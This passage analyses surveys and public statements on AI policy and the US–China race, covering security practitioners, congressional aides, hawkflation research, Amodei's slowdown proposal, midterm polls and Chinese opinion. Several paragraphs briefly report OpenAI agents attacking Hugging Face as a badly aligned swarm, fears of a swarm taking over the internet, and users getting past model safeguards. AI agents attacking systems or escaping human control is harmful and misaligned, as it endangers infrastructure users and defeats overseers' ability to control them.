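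This design is better than most public polls' on safety and speed because respondents state how much risk they would accept, rather than reacting to a pollster's description of the risk. Someone who intensely fears China can enter a high threshold. The result suggests that most of these professionals think the pursuit of leadership already carries at least as much risk as it is worth.

"At or above" includes ties, so the 61% counts anyone who entered 1% for both questions, and anyone who entered zero for both, who presumably isn't worried at all. The sample is also small. If all 111 people had answered both questions, the margin of error would be about 9 points by the formula for random samples, and if fewer than about 76 had, the margin would include an even split. IST chose people for their experience, not at random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

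The 61% figure also does not measure support for a slowdown. A respondent over the threshold could want better safeguards at the same speed, or could think that China would create the same danger if the United States held back, so giving up the lead would not make anyone safer. To measure support for a slowdown, IST would have to ask the same people whether they would accept a unilateral or a conditional one.

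On relations with China, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the two countries. Forty-two respondents with nuclear, chemical or biological expertise answered extra questions about AI in nuclear command and control. Of these, 72% supported confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how each side uses AI in these systems, and 62% supported red lines on specific uses. Such agreements could include China without slowing AI development, and they resemble the treaty on autonomous weapons that most of the public supports. These respondents doubted that norms and diplomacy would reduce the risks much, so they may only have thought these steps worth trying.

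The timing of the surveys probably lowered respondents' concern about catastrophe. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) points out that IST closed its survey just before OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. CFR had finished a month earlier.

### Congressional staff and local officials

Surveys of congressional aides cover AI regulation but not China. In a poll by CNCT's Capitol Pulse, 86% of aides chose government over private industry as the regulator of AI, including 96% of Democratic aides and 77% of Republican ones, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. The 86% is a simple average of the two parties, and HillFaith doesn't say how many aides responded. On another question in the series, 57% favoured combining federal and state rules, according to Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey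 Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (February 2026). Aides were choosing who should write the rules, so supporters of very light rules and supporters of strict ones could have given the same answers.

Few senior congressional aides expect Congress to pass AI legislation soon. In April 2026, only 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, according to *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' regular survey of chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar staff. In the 2024 survey, 13% thought Congress would pass AI regulation that year, though 63% said the member they worked for thought it important to prioritise legislation against AI's risks. These surveys are small. The November 2025 edition had 85 respondents and a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference between 11% and 13% is too small to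 be meaningful. The gap between what members reportedly want and what their aides expect is large enough to be real, but aides may also have been reluctant to say that their boss considered any risk unimportant.

Researchers usually have to infer legislators' opinions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) inferred members' views of China from bills, speeches, articles and informal interviews with staff, and warned that some members talk about China much more than others. This method therefore gives the most weight to the members who speak most.

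The best survey of elected officials covers local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on random samples of officials from counties, towns and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds.

| Local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
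| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 6. It rose most among Republicans, and the gap between the parties narrowed from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT is the most likely cause, given the size and timing of the change, though other events that year may have contributed. Officials' views of AI can therefore shift quickly, so CFR's and IST's results may not reflect settled opinion.

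Hatz and colleagues did not ask about China either. Across the two surveys, 56% of respondents thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely by 2050, and 38% thought it would help the American economy grow. Officials with more education were somewhat less worried about war. The policy closest to competing with China was subsidies for making advanced chips and other AI hardware in the United States. Democrats favoured these more than Republicans did, although in surveys of the public Republicans put more weight on American leadership in AI. The difference may simply reflect Republican dislike of subsidies, and it shows that people who want the United States to keep its lead don't necessarily support the same policies for doing so.

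These officials have little to do with foreign policy. More than half thought it unlikely that their local government would make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make them.

### Whether elites see China as a bigger threat than the public does

With so few questions about AI, the best available evidence on how elites would see the AI rivalry comes from surveys about China in general. In the summer of 2020, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the University of Texas surveyed 927 foreign-policy "opinion leaders", among them executive branch officials, congressional staff, academics, think-tank scholars and journalists. The Council put the same questions to 2,111 members of the public. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Divisions on US-China Policy*, give these results:

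| Position in 2020 | Republican leaders | Republican public | Democratic leaders | Democratic public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rise is a critical threat | 85% | 67% | 45% | 47% |
| Limit the growth of China's power | 88% | 64% | 44% | 36% |
| Use US troops to defend Taiwan | 85% | 43% | 63% | 40% |

On the first question, Republican leaders were much more alarmed than Republican voters, while Democratic leaders were no more alarmed than Democratic voters. The gap between the parties was 40 points among leaders and 20 among voters. On limiting China's power, it was 44 points among leaders and 28 among voters. Taiwan was the only issue on which leaders in both parties were clearly more hawkish than the public.

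A single figure for "elite opinion" would therefore depend on how many Republicans were in the sample. The Council did not weight the professions to match their real sizes, and its 2020 data are old for this field. But leaders were again more divided in Lin and Ralston's survey two years later, this time with former officials as a separate group.

Lin and Ralston surveyed about 1,270 experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. The experts included 789 academics, 231 think-tank researchers and 255 policymakers who had held posts at assistant director level or above under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump. Everyone rated from 0 to 6 how far they agreed that China's Belt and Road Initiative is a threat to the American national interest. The initiative, begun in 2013, is a programme of Chinese investment in ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad.

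Policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than each of the other three groups, whose averages were close to neutral. Within the think tanks, self-described security experts rated it about half a point higher than their colleagues, and self-described East Asia experts rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts. Lin and Ralston suggest that security and regional experts differ because of their training, since security experts tend to interpret China in light of past wars between great powers, while regional experts look at the details of Chinese politics.

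The party gap was 1.05 points among policymakers and 0.28 among the public. A larger share of Republicans among policymakers can't by itself explain why they look more alarmed. With a party gap of 1.05 points, that share would have to be 78 percentage points higher than in a comparison group to produce a difference of 0.82 points (0.82 / 1.05).

Many members of the public had probably never heard of the Belt and Road Initiative, and people with no opinion tend to pick the middle of a scale. That would pull the public's average towards neutral whatever people thought of China, which might explain some of the result. This explanation is less convincing for the academics and think-tank researchers, who scored close to the public.

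### Whether a conciliatory message reassures them

Lin and Ralston also ran an experiment. All respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said in an interview about projects in Africa that concerns about the initiative were exaggerated. A control group read nothing else. The rest read one of three reasons, chosen at random:

- **A costly signal.** China was waiving and restructuring African countries' debts, which costs it money and answers the charge that it traps borrowers.
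- **Mutual gains.** Africa could benefit, and so could the United States if it joined, because the initiative was a "non-zero-sum enterprise that generates benefits for all".
- **Fairness.** The United States invests in Africa too, so criticising China for doing so is a double standard.

| Group | Message | Change in perceived threat (0–6 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Think-tank researchers | Debt relief | −0.50 |
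| Republican, security and East Asia experts | Mutual gains | about −0.53 |
| Policymakers | Fairness | about +0.23 |
| The public | Fairness | about +0.23 |

The debt relief result fits the idea that actions that require a sacrifice are more believable than words. The appeal to fairness backfired, perhaps because some Americans heard it as a demand for equal status. The explicitly non-zero-sum message worked among three kinds of expert who otherwise disagree about China, which is the most encouraging result for supporters of cooperation.

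None of the messages reassured policymakers, and Lin and Ralston consider the pessimistic possibility that policymakers' views may be hard to change. The experiment gives only weak support for that. If the 255 policymakers were split evenly, about 64 saw each message. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the margin of error for each message's effect would be about 0.5 points. A message could have lowered policymakers' sense of threat by 0.3 points without the researchers detecting it. By the same calculation, the 0.23-point rise among policymakers could easily be due to chance, while the rise among the much larger public sample is probably real.

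The mutual gains result also calls for caution because it appeared in three subgroups of the experts, and researchers who examine more subgroups are more likely to find an effect by chance. Repeating the experiment on those groups would test whether the effect is real.

The survey's ranking of the groups should apply to AI better than its experiment does. Former officials and security experts probably worry more about Chinese AI than regional experts and academics do, since their general outlook on China would affect their views on both subjects. The experiment is harder to apply because a railway in Kenya can plainly benefit Africans, Chinese lenders and American importers together, while AI has military uses for which a lead matters in itself. A Chinese minister who called his country's AI "non-zero-sum" would therefore have a harder case to make. A costly signal about AI would also be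 different. It might involve opening a data centre to foreign inspectors, and no one has tested how American officials would react to that.

Both surveys also came before the American public became much friendlier to China between 2024 and 2026. Unless elites did too, the gap between policymakers and the public is probably wider now than Lin and Ralston found.

### Pressure to sound hawkish

All these results depend on foreign-policy professionals telling researchers what they think. Cerny and Truex (2024) tested whether they do in *Under Pressure*, using a survey conducted between August and October 2023. The researchers emailed 7,841 staff and associates of 102 American think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 (6.3%) completed the survey. Two thirds of respondents worked for a think tank or other non-profit organisation, and 43% had some government experience, but only 3% worked in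 government at the time.

Cerny and Truex told a randomly chosen half of the respondents that their answers were anonymous. They told the other half that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center would see their answers, and asked them to type their names. Both groups then answered the same questions about China. If professionals feel they must sound tough on China, those who gave their names should have sounded tougher.

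The anonymous group's answers show what these professionals say when their views cannot be attributed to them. Cerny and Truex weighted the figures to match the party balance of the Washington area, since 73% of respondents leaned Democratic and only 11% Republican.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The US should cooperate with China on issues of shared concern | 78% | 13% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan if China invades | 57% | 24% |
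| Without rapid action to contain China, US security will be in jeopardy | 34% | 43% |
| Engagement with China was a failure in the long run | 28% | 43% |
| The US should restrict Chinese students' access to its universities | 17% | 63% |
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 93% |

About 86% had an unfavourable opinion of China. One interviewee said there is consensus on the diagnosis but not on the prescription. The finding that 78% favoured cooperation is relevant to AI safety, which looks like an issue of shared concern. But the survey statement did not mention AI or any disadvantage of cooperating, and it would be hard to disagree with in the abstract.

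Asking for names made little difference overall. Respondents who gave theirs were slightly more likely to call China an enemy, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the researchers' main preregistered prediction failed.

At the end of the survey, 108 respondents (22%) said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China. In this group, those who had given their names seemed more likely than those who had not to call China an enemy, to want rapid containment and to support defending Taiwan. The differences were between a quarter and a half of a point on five-point scales. Of the 75 people who described the pressure, 60 said it pushed towards being tougher on China. About a third of the least confrontational quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16% of the most confrontational quarter.

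If 22% of respondents shifted their answers by half a point and the rest didn't change theirs, the average would move by only 0.11 points. The margin of error for the full sample was probably around 0.2, so the overall result doesn't rule out some real distortion.

There are two reasons to doubt the result for the pressured group. First, Cerny and Truex hadn't planned that analysis, and they asked about pressure after the experiment, so being asked for a name may have influenced who reported feeling pressured. Second, some people left the survey when asked for their names, and the named group ended up with 222 people, compared with 273 in the anonymous group. Those who left tended to be friendlier to China, so their departure could make the named group look more hawkish even if no one changed an answer. Cerny and Truex argue that it instead hid some of the effect, because the people most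 likely to adjust their answers quit before doing so. Both could be true, and the data can't fully separate them.

The researchers also interviewed 55 professionals, one of whom described "hawkflation". This person guessed that colleagues who are a 5 on a ten-point scale from dove to hawk talk about China as if they were a 7, but thought that the exaggeration was in their general tone and that few misrepresented their views on specific issues.

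More often, according to Cerny and Truex, people keep their views but borrow hawkish language to be heard. They open by calling China a serious challenge, then make their more moderate point. Some organisations avoid the word "engagement" with Congress. One survey respondent said that using "engagement" or "cooperation" marks a person as a marginal voice. Hawks reported no need to adopt moderate language. Interviewees who hoped to serve in government felt the pressure to sound hawkish most, along with younger people, women, and Chinese Americans who worried that others would question their loyalty.

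The experiment didn't match the interviews on age. Senior staff were the ones whose answers became more hostile to China when they gave their names, though with so many subgroups that could be chance. Not everyone agreed that the pressure exists. Several interviewees rejected the word "groupthink", and a few respondents had felt pressure to tone down criticism of China. Cerny and Truex, both Democrats who have publicly taken less confrontational positions, acknowledge that this may have affected whom they could reach.

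### How to read elite surveys in light of hawkflation

Confidential surveys appear fairly safe from hawkflation. IST kept responses confidential and CFR promised not to attribute answers without permission, so their respondents had little reason to exaggerate. Hawkflation probably also doesn't explain why Lin and Ralston's policymakers saw a greater threat than others did. Half a point on a five-point scale is equivalent to 0.75 points on their 0 to 6 scale, since each is an eighth of the range. Even if every policymaker had exaggerated by that much and no one else had, the resulting gap would be smaller than the smallest one they found, 0.82.

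Public statements deserve more suspicion than confidential survey answers. Cerny and Truex's respondents revealed their names only to two researchers, and some still seem to have adjusted their answers or dropped out. People must feel more pressure when they testify to Congress or write articles that future employers may read. A think-tank researcher who privately favours a mutual slowdown in AI development has good reason to describe it in public as a way to beat China, or not to mention it.

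Hawkflation can also distort predictions of what other people will do. Professionals who hear colleagues exaggerate may conclude that the field is more hawkish than it is, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Cerny and Truex suspect this has happened, though they say it is hard to prove, and they were surprised by how moderate the answers were. When CFR's respondents predicted fragmented AI governance, they were partly predicting what other elites would accept. If they overestimate how many of their peers would oppose a deal with China, their forecasts are too pessimistic.

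A survey of elites on AI could test for pluralistic ignorance by asking respondents whether they would support a conditional slowdown and what share of their colleagues they think would. A large gap between the average guess and the actual share would be direct evidence of it. Asking a random half of respondents for their names, as Cerny and Truex did, would show whether supporting a slowdown carries the same professional risk as sounding soft on China.

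## What officials and AI companies say, and whether opinion constrains them

Public statements tell us less than confidential surveys about what officials and executives privately think, but they show which arguments officials and executives expect to win support. In 2025 and 2026, people on nearly every side of American AI policy cited the race with China, often to support opposite policies.

### The administration's case for speed

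Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. The White House explained its approach that July in America's AI Action Plan. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* quotes the plan's central claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. The White House concluded that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

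In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). He also said that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead." The two governments had agreed a month earlier to hold formal talks on AI governance. Bessent's argument doesn't rule out a conditional slowdown, because the United States could keep its lead if both countries slowed equally.

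Trump has been less open to any slowdown. After Dario Amodei's call for restraint on 12 September 2026, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Two days later he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that the one guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The day before those posts, he had accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

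These posts claim that advanced AI isn't dangerous and that slowing down would help China. The second claim depends heavily on the first, because if the danger is a hoax, a slowdown has no benefit and even a small chance of losing the lead is reason enough to reject it. If the danger is real, the president has to weigh it against the lead, as the government in Katzke and Futerman's example does. Trump hasn't publicly made that comparison.

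The Trump administration has also acted against AI companies when it saw a specific security threat. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the US has no AI safety law. The same month Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of" the US lead in AI.

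### Legislators who want opposite things from the same race

Members of Congress from both parties say the United States must win the AI race with China, but they disagree about what it should do. The table, based mostly on reporting from Roll Call and Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, shows how officials and executives have used this argument.

| Speaker | When | Policy the race was meant to justify |
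|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | September 2025 | Letting AI companies seek temporary relief from regulations |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser | September 2025 | Judging success by market share, which favours selling abroad, including to China |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Refusing to sell advanced chips to China |
| Representative Brett Guthrie, Republican | January 2026 | Letting the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries |
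| Representative Gregory Meeks, Democrat | January 2026 | Restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| Representative Andy Barr, Republican | Early 2026 | Producing more coal to power data centres |
| Representative Brian Mast, Republican | 2026 | Requiring chips to report their location, to catch smuggling |

Part of the disagreement over these policies is about what winning means. Selling chips to China helps if winning means that most of the world runs on American technology, but hurts if it means having the best models. Mast has a third idea, that a country six days ahead can find and fix its own security holes, while a rival six days ahead can exploit them.

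Some people in Washington find the argument too convenient. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a January hearing that the phrase had become commonplace and asked "what strategies do we have?" Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but people use the argument to "unlock" policies that should be justified on their own merits. A few legislators reject the framing. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, and conservatives criticised him for it.

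A poll finding that most people think leading in AI is important does not mean they support deregulation. Meeks, for example, wants tighter export controls for the same reason.

### The companies that asked to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process that could outpace people's ability to control it. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet".

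Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though he did not ask for a halt to training. Governments would help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance.

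Amodei's essay accepts much of the administration's view of China. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reading of the essay, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He supports a unilateral slowdown no longer than democracies' lead over Chinese projects, and a longer one only if China cooperates. If American companies were six months ahead, for example, they could spend up to six extra months on safety without waiting for China. Trump objects even to a slowdown within the lead.

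Other executives supported Amodei. Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown, called the risks overblown.

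Critics questioned the motives of those who signed up. Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals, and said the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. The same rules can hardly both ruin Anthropic and protect it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic shouldn't set the pace because it is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

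Self-interest probably doesn't explain the whole episode, because Altman and Hassabis run companies that a freeze in the rankings could hurt. It also has no bearing on whether the US would lose its lead by slowing down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and makes a quantitative case that the main American advantage is compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI), about nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months.

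Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If their AI were equally good, the American lab's research would be about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of its compute advantage. By the same rule, an American lab that used only twice its rival's compute for research would still work about 1.4 times as fast, and would have over 40% of its compute left for safety work and customers.

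Parrack considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls might stop working. The second is a real concern because the administration, which wants to race, has advanced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. These sales would weaken the advantage that would make a slowdown safe.

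### Did industry create the race?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies spread the race framing because it served them. Its evidence covers nearly a decade:

- In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
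- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, which was questioning him about a privacy scandal, that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI."
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".
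- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

This is strong evidence that companies used the framing to win contracts and fight regulation, but weaker evidence that they created it. Transformer dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, so the original alarm was a response to Chinese policy. Roll Call reports that Cruz had already warned a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2016 against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia.

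Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic citing it in favour of chip export controls and Nvidia citing it against them. Biden's government imposed the controls anyway, so officials were not simply doing what chip companies wanted. Transformer attributes Biden's policy partly to research centres funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer discloses this, and its account is more credible because it criticises its funder.

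Nobody appears to have measured whether the campaigns changed public opinion. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, a nationalist article about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect, but one short text is weak evidence about the effect of years of advertising.

People who take the rivalry seriously reply that it doesn't matter who popularised the idea if the danger is real. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent, and that countries adopting its technology may adopt those practices. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads will shape the rules that govern AI. Amodei also warns of military threats, such as AI-driven drones, and of the risk that Chinese projects will lose control of their systems. Chinese companies are also catching up,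 as DeepSeek's success in 2025 showed.

China's intentions are less clear. Transformer points out that the government's main AI strategy never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards general AI. The state has also made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a national AGI project would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. A government can also change its strategy faster than its rivals can respond.

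Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. One remark gives their warning a little support. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant there said the opening line about "global dominance" made life harder for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. The remark describes a way that talking about AI as a race could cause one.

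Much of this dispute is about two different races, one to build superintelligence and one to build AI weapons. China could be uninterested in superintelligence and still build AI weapons that threaten Taiwan or hack American hospitals, so evidence about its AGI ambitions doesn't refute Lang or Mast. A real Chinese threat also doesn't show that a particular safety rule would make the US lose its lead. Bauschard asks what the lead consists of, how large it must be to matter and how long it would last, questions that officials who oppose rules because of China rarely answer.

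### Why majorities for caution have changed so little

In polls, most voters choose safety rules over speed, though by a smaller margin when the lead over China is at stake. In October 2026, most also told Reuters and Ipsos that Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-September, and Garekar describes its leaders as saying that something should be done but having no plan.

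One likely reason is that people give AI little weight when they vote or rank their concerns. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (*NEW POLL*, 2026). A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

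That leaves about 2% of voters who did both. So about 7% of those who think AI will probably kill everyone named it as a top issue (2 of 27), only slightly more than the 5% or 6% of everyone else who did (4 of 73).

The Argument's headline goes too far in saying these voters "don't care", because the poll doesn't distinguish a voter who ranks AI third from one who ranks it last. Some may also have called extinction likely without believing it. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

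The poll came before the Hugging Face attack and the September argument over slowing down, either of which might have raised AI's importance. But when pollsters surveyed voters for Alex Bores's organisation that September, AI still ranked last of 13 issues. Warnings and a harmless accident may not be enough to make voters give AI a higher priority.

If those 6% of voters decided on AI alone and 80% of them wanted caution, a cautious candidate would gain roughly 3.6 points on an opponent who favoured speed (6 × (0.8 − 0.2)). If nine in ten of them would have voted the same way regardless, the gain falls to about 0.4 points. Candidates must weigh that gain against organised political spending by the industry's supporters. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

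### Which candidates do cautious voters support?

In late September 2026, 71% of registered voters said they prefer candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI, according to the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether they would change their vote over the issue. A Republican, for example, can prefer a Republican who favours guardrails and still vote for one who doesn't.

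Voters also don't clearly associate caution with one party. Quinnipiac found that 42% thought Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% thought Republicans would. That 13-point lead is almost the same as the Democrats' 12-point lead in the contest for the House, so it may only reflect general support for Democrats. Sixteen percent gave no opinion, the highest share for any of the seven issues Quinnipiac asked about.

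Other polls disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in September, and Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small one in October. But Neal Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports a small Republican edge in a New York Times and Siena poll. In an NBC News poll in late February and early March, 20% favoured Republicans, 19% Democrats and 33% neither. Voters who want AI rules can't reward the party that supports them if they don't know which party that is.

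The clearest example is how Republicans see Trump. A survey of 1,007 likely voters, fielded on 15 and 16 September 2026, asked what they prioritised in AI and what they thought Trump did. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives the results:

| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety first | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Thinks Trump puts safety first | 13% | 3% | 28% | 9% |
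| Thinks Trump puts innovation first | 55% | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Approves of Trump's AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Approves of Trump as president | 37% | 4% | 77% | 32% |

At least 15% of Republicans (73 + 42 − 100) put safety first and think Trump doesn't. But only 18% of Republicans disapproved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Most Republicans who want more caution either haven't noticed that Trump disagrees with them or don't hold it against him.

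The document does not name its sponsor, which was probably the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The description of the sample nearly repeats the wording in the institute's *New Polling* (2026), and the institute's June survey had the same size and almost the same weighting. The question also did not mention any downside of putting safety first, so the 76% is less informative than the gap between what voters want and what they see in Trump.

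Disapproval of Trump's record on AI was also high before Amodei's call. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on 14 September, reports that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March. The figure was 52% in the likely-voter poll, which let people say they were unsure, and 67% in the AP-NORC poll. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the results give no sign that Trump lost much support by calling the warnings a hoax. Navigator Research found that opinion of AI itself improved, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October.

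### AI and China in the 2026 midterms

Before the elections of 3 November 2026, AI seemed likely to affect votes mainly through electricity bills. In an August Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of voters said the cost of living would matter most to their vote (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen candidates "running hard" on AI safety, and that voters blamed data centres for rising energy prices.

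Data centres became a prominent issue in several major election races. UMass Poll found that 65% of respondents opposed having one in their community, nearly half of all respondents strongly, while 11% supported it. Republicans were also opposed, by 52% to 18%. This fits the idea that AI matters to voters when it affects their own community, as a data centre does, more than when the concern is a distant risk such as extinction.

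Cassino thought that the race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he noted that politicians had made a similar appeal over the war in Iran, asking people to accept higher energy prices for national security, and that "voters by and large aren't buying that." If he is right, China helped candidates more in justifying policies they already wanted than in winning over opponents.

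All these polls were taken before the vote, so they can't show whether AI decided any race. That would take a post-election survey asking voters what influenced them, with AI safety, data centres and competition with China as separate answers. A single "AI" option would combine voters angry about their power bills with voters afraid of extinction, and a win driven by one concern could be mistaken for a mandate on the other.

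Trump appears not to have changed his position in the two weeks after the election. On 18 November, EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* still described him as favouring limited regulation, voluntary safeguards and self-policing by companies. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll it covers, 26% of registered voters approved of his handling of AI. He can't run for president again, so low ratings constrain him mainly through Republicans in Congress, who face voters. But for few of those voters had AI been a reason to choose one candidate over another.

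## Opinion in China and in third countries

A conditional slowdown would need China's agreement, but Chinese opinion is harder to measure than American opinion. Respondents may hide views that the Communist Party dislikes, and they get much of their news from media the Party controls. The available surveys also contain far more questions about the United States than about AI.

### How Chinese people see the United States

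The best sample comes from a telephone survey that NORC ran between 25 April and 16 June 2025, calling random mobile numbers and interviewing 1,002 adults in mainland China. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, report that 17% consider the United States a friend of China and 83% do not. Smeltz and Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, compare the survey with American ones:

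| Position | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with the other country or limit its power, as appropriate | 61% | 60% |
| Mainly limit the other country's power | 15% | 18% |
| Their country should be the dominant world leader | 41% | 22% (2023) |
| Their country should share leadership | 48% | 66% (2023) |
| Technology is a very important source of their country's influence | 76% | 62% |
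| Trade between the two strengthens their country's security | 71% | 47% |

The near tie in the first row isn't very informative, because "as appropriate" lets people avoid choosing. The gap on dominance is more informative. Chinese respondents were almost twice as likely as Americans to want their country to be dominant, so a race for first place would have supporters in China too.

People can want their country to be first without thinking that the other side's gains are its losses, and few Chinese people seem to think this about trade with the United States. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025. Its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports that nearly half thought trade had benefited both countries equally, 32% thought China had gained more and 9% thought the United States had.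 At most 41% could therefore see trade as zero-sum, and many of them probably think that both countries gained, but unequally.

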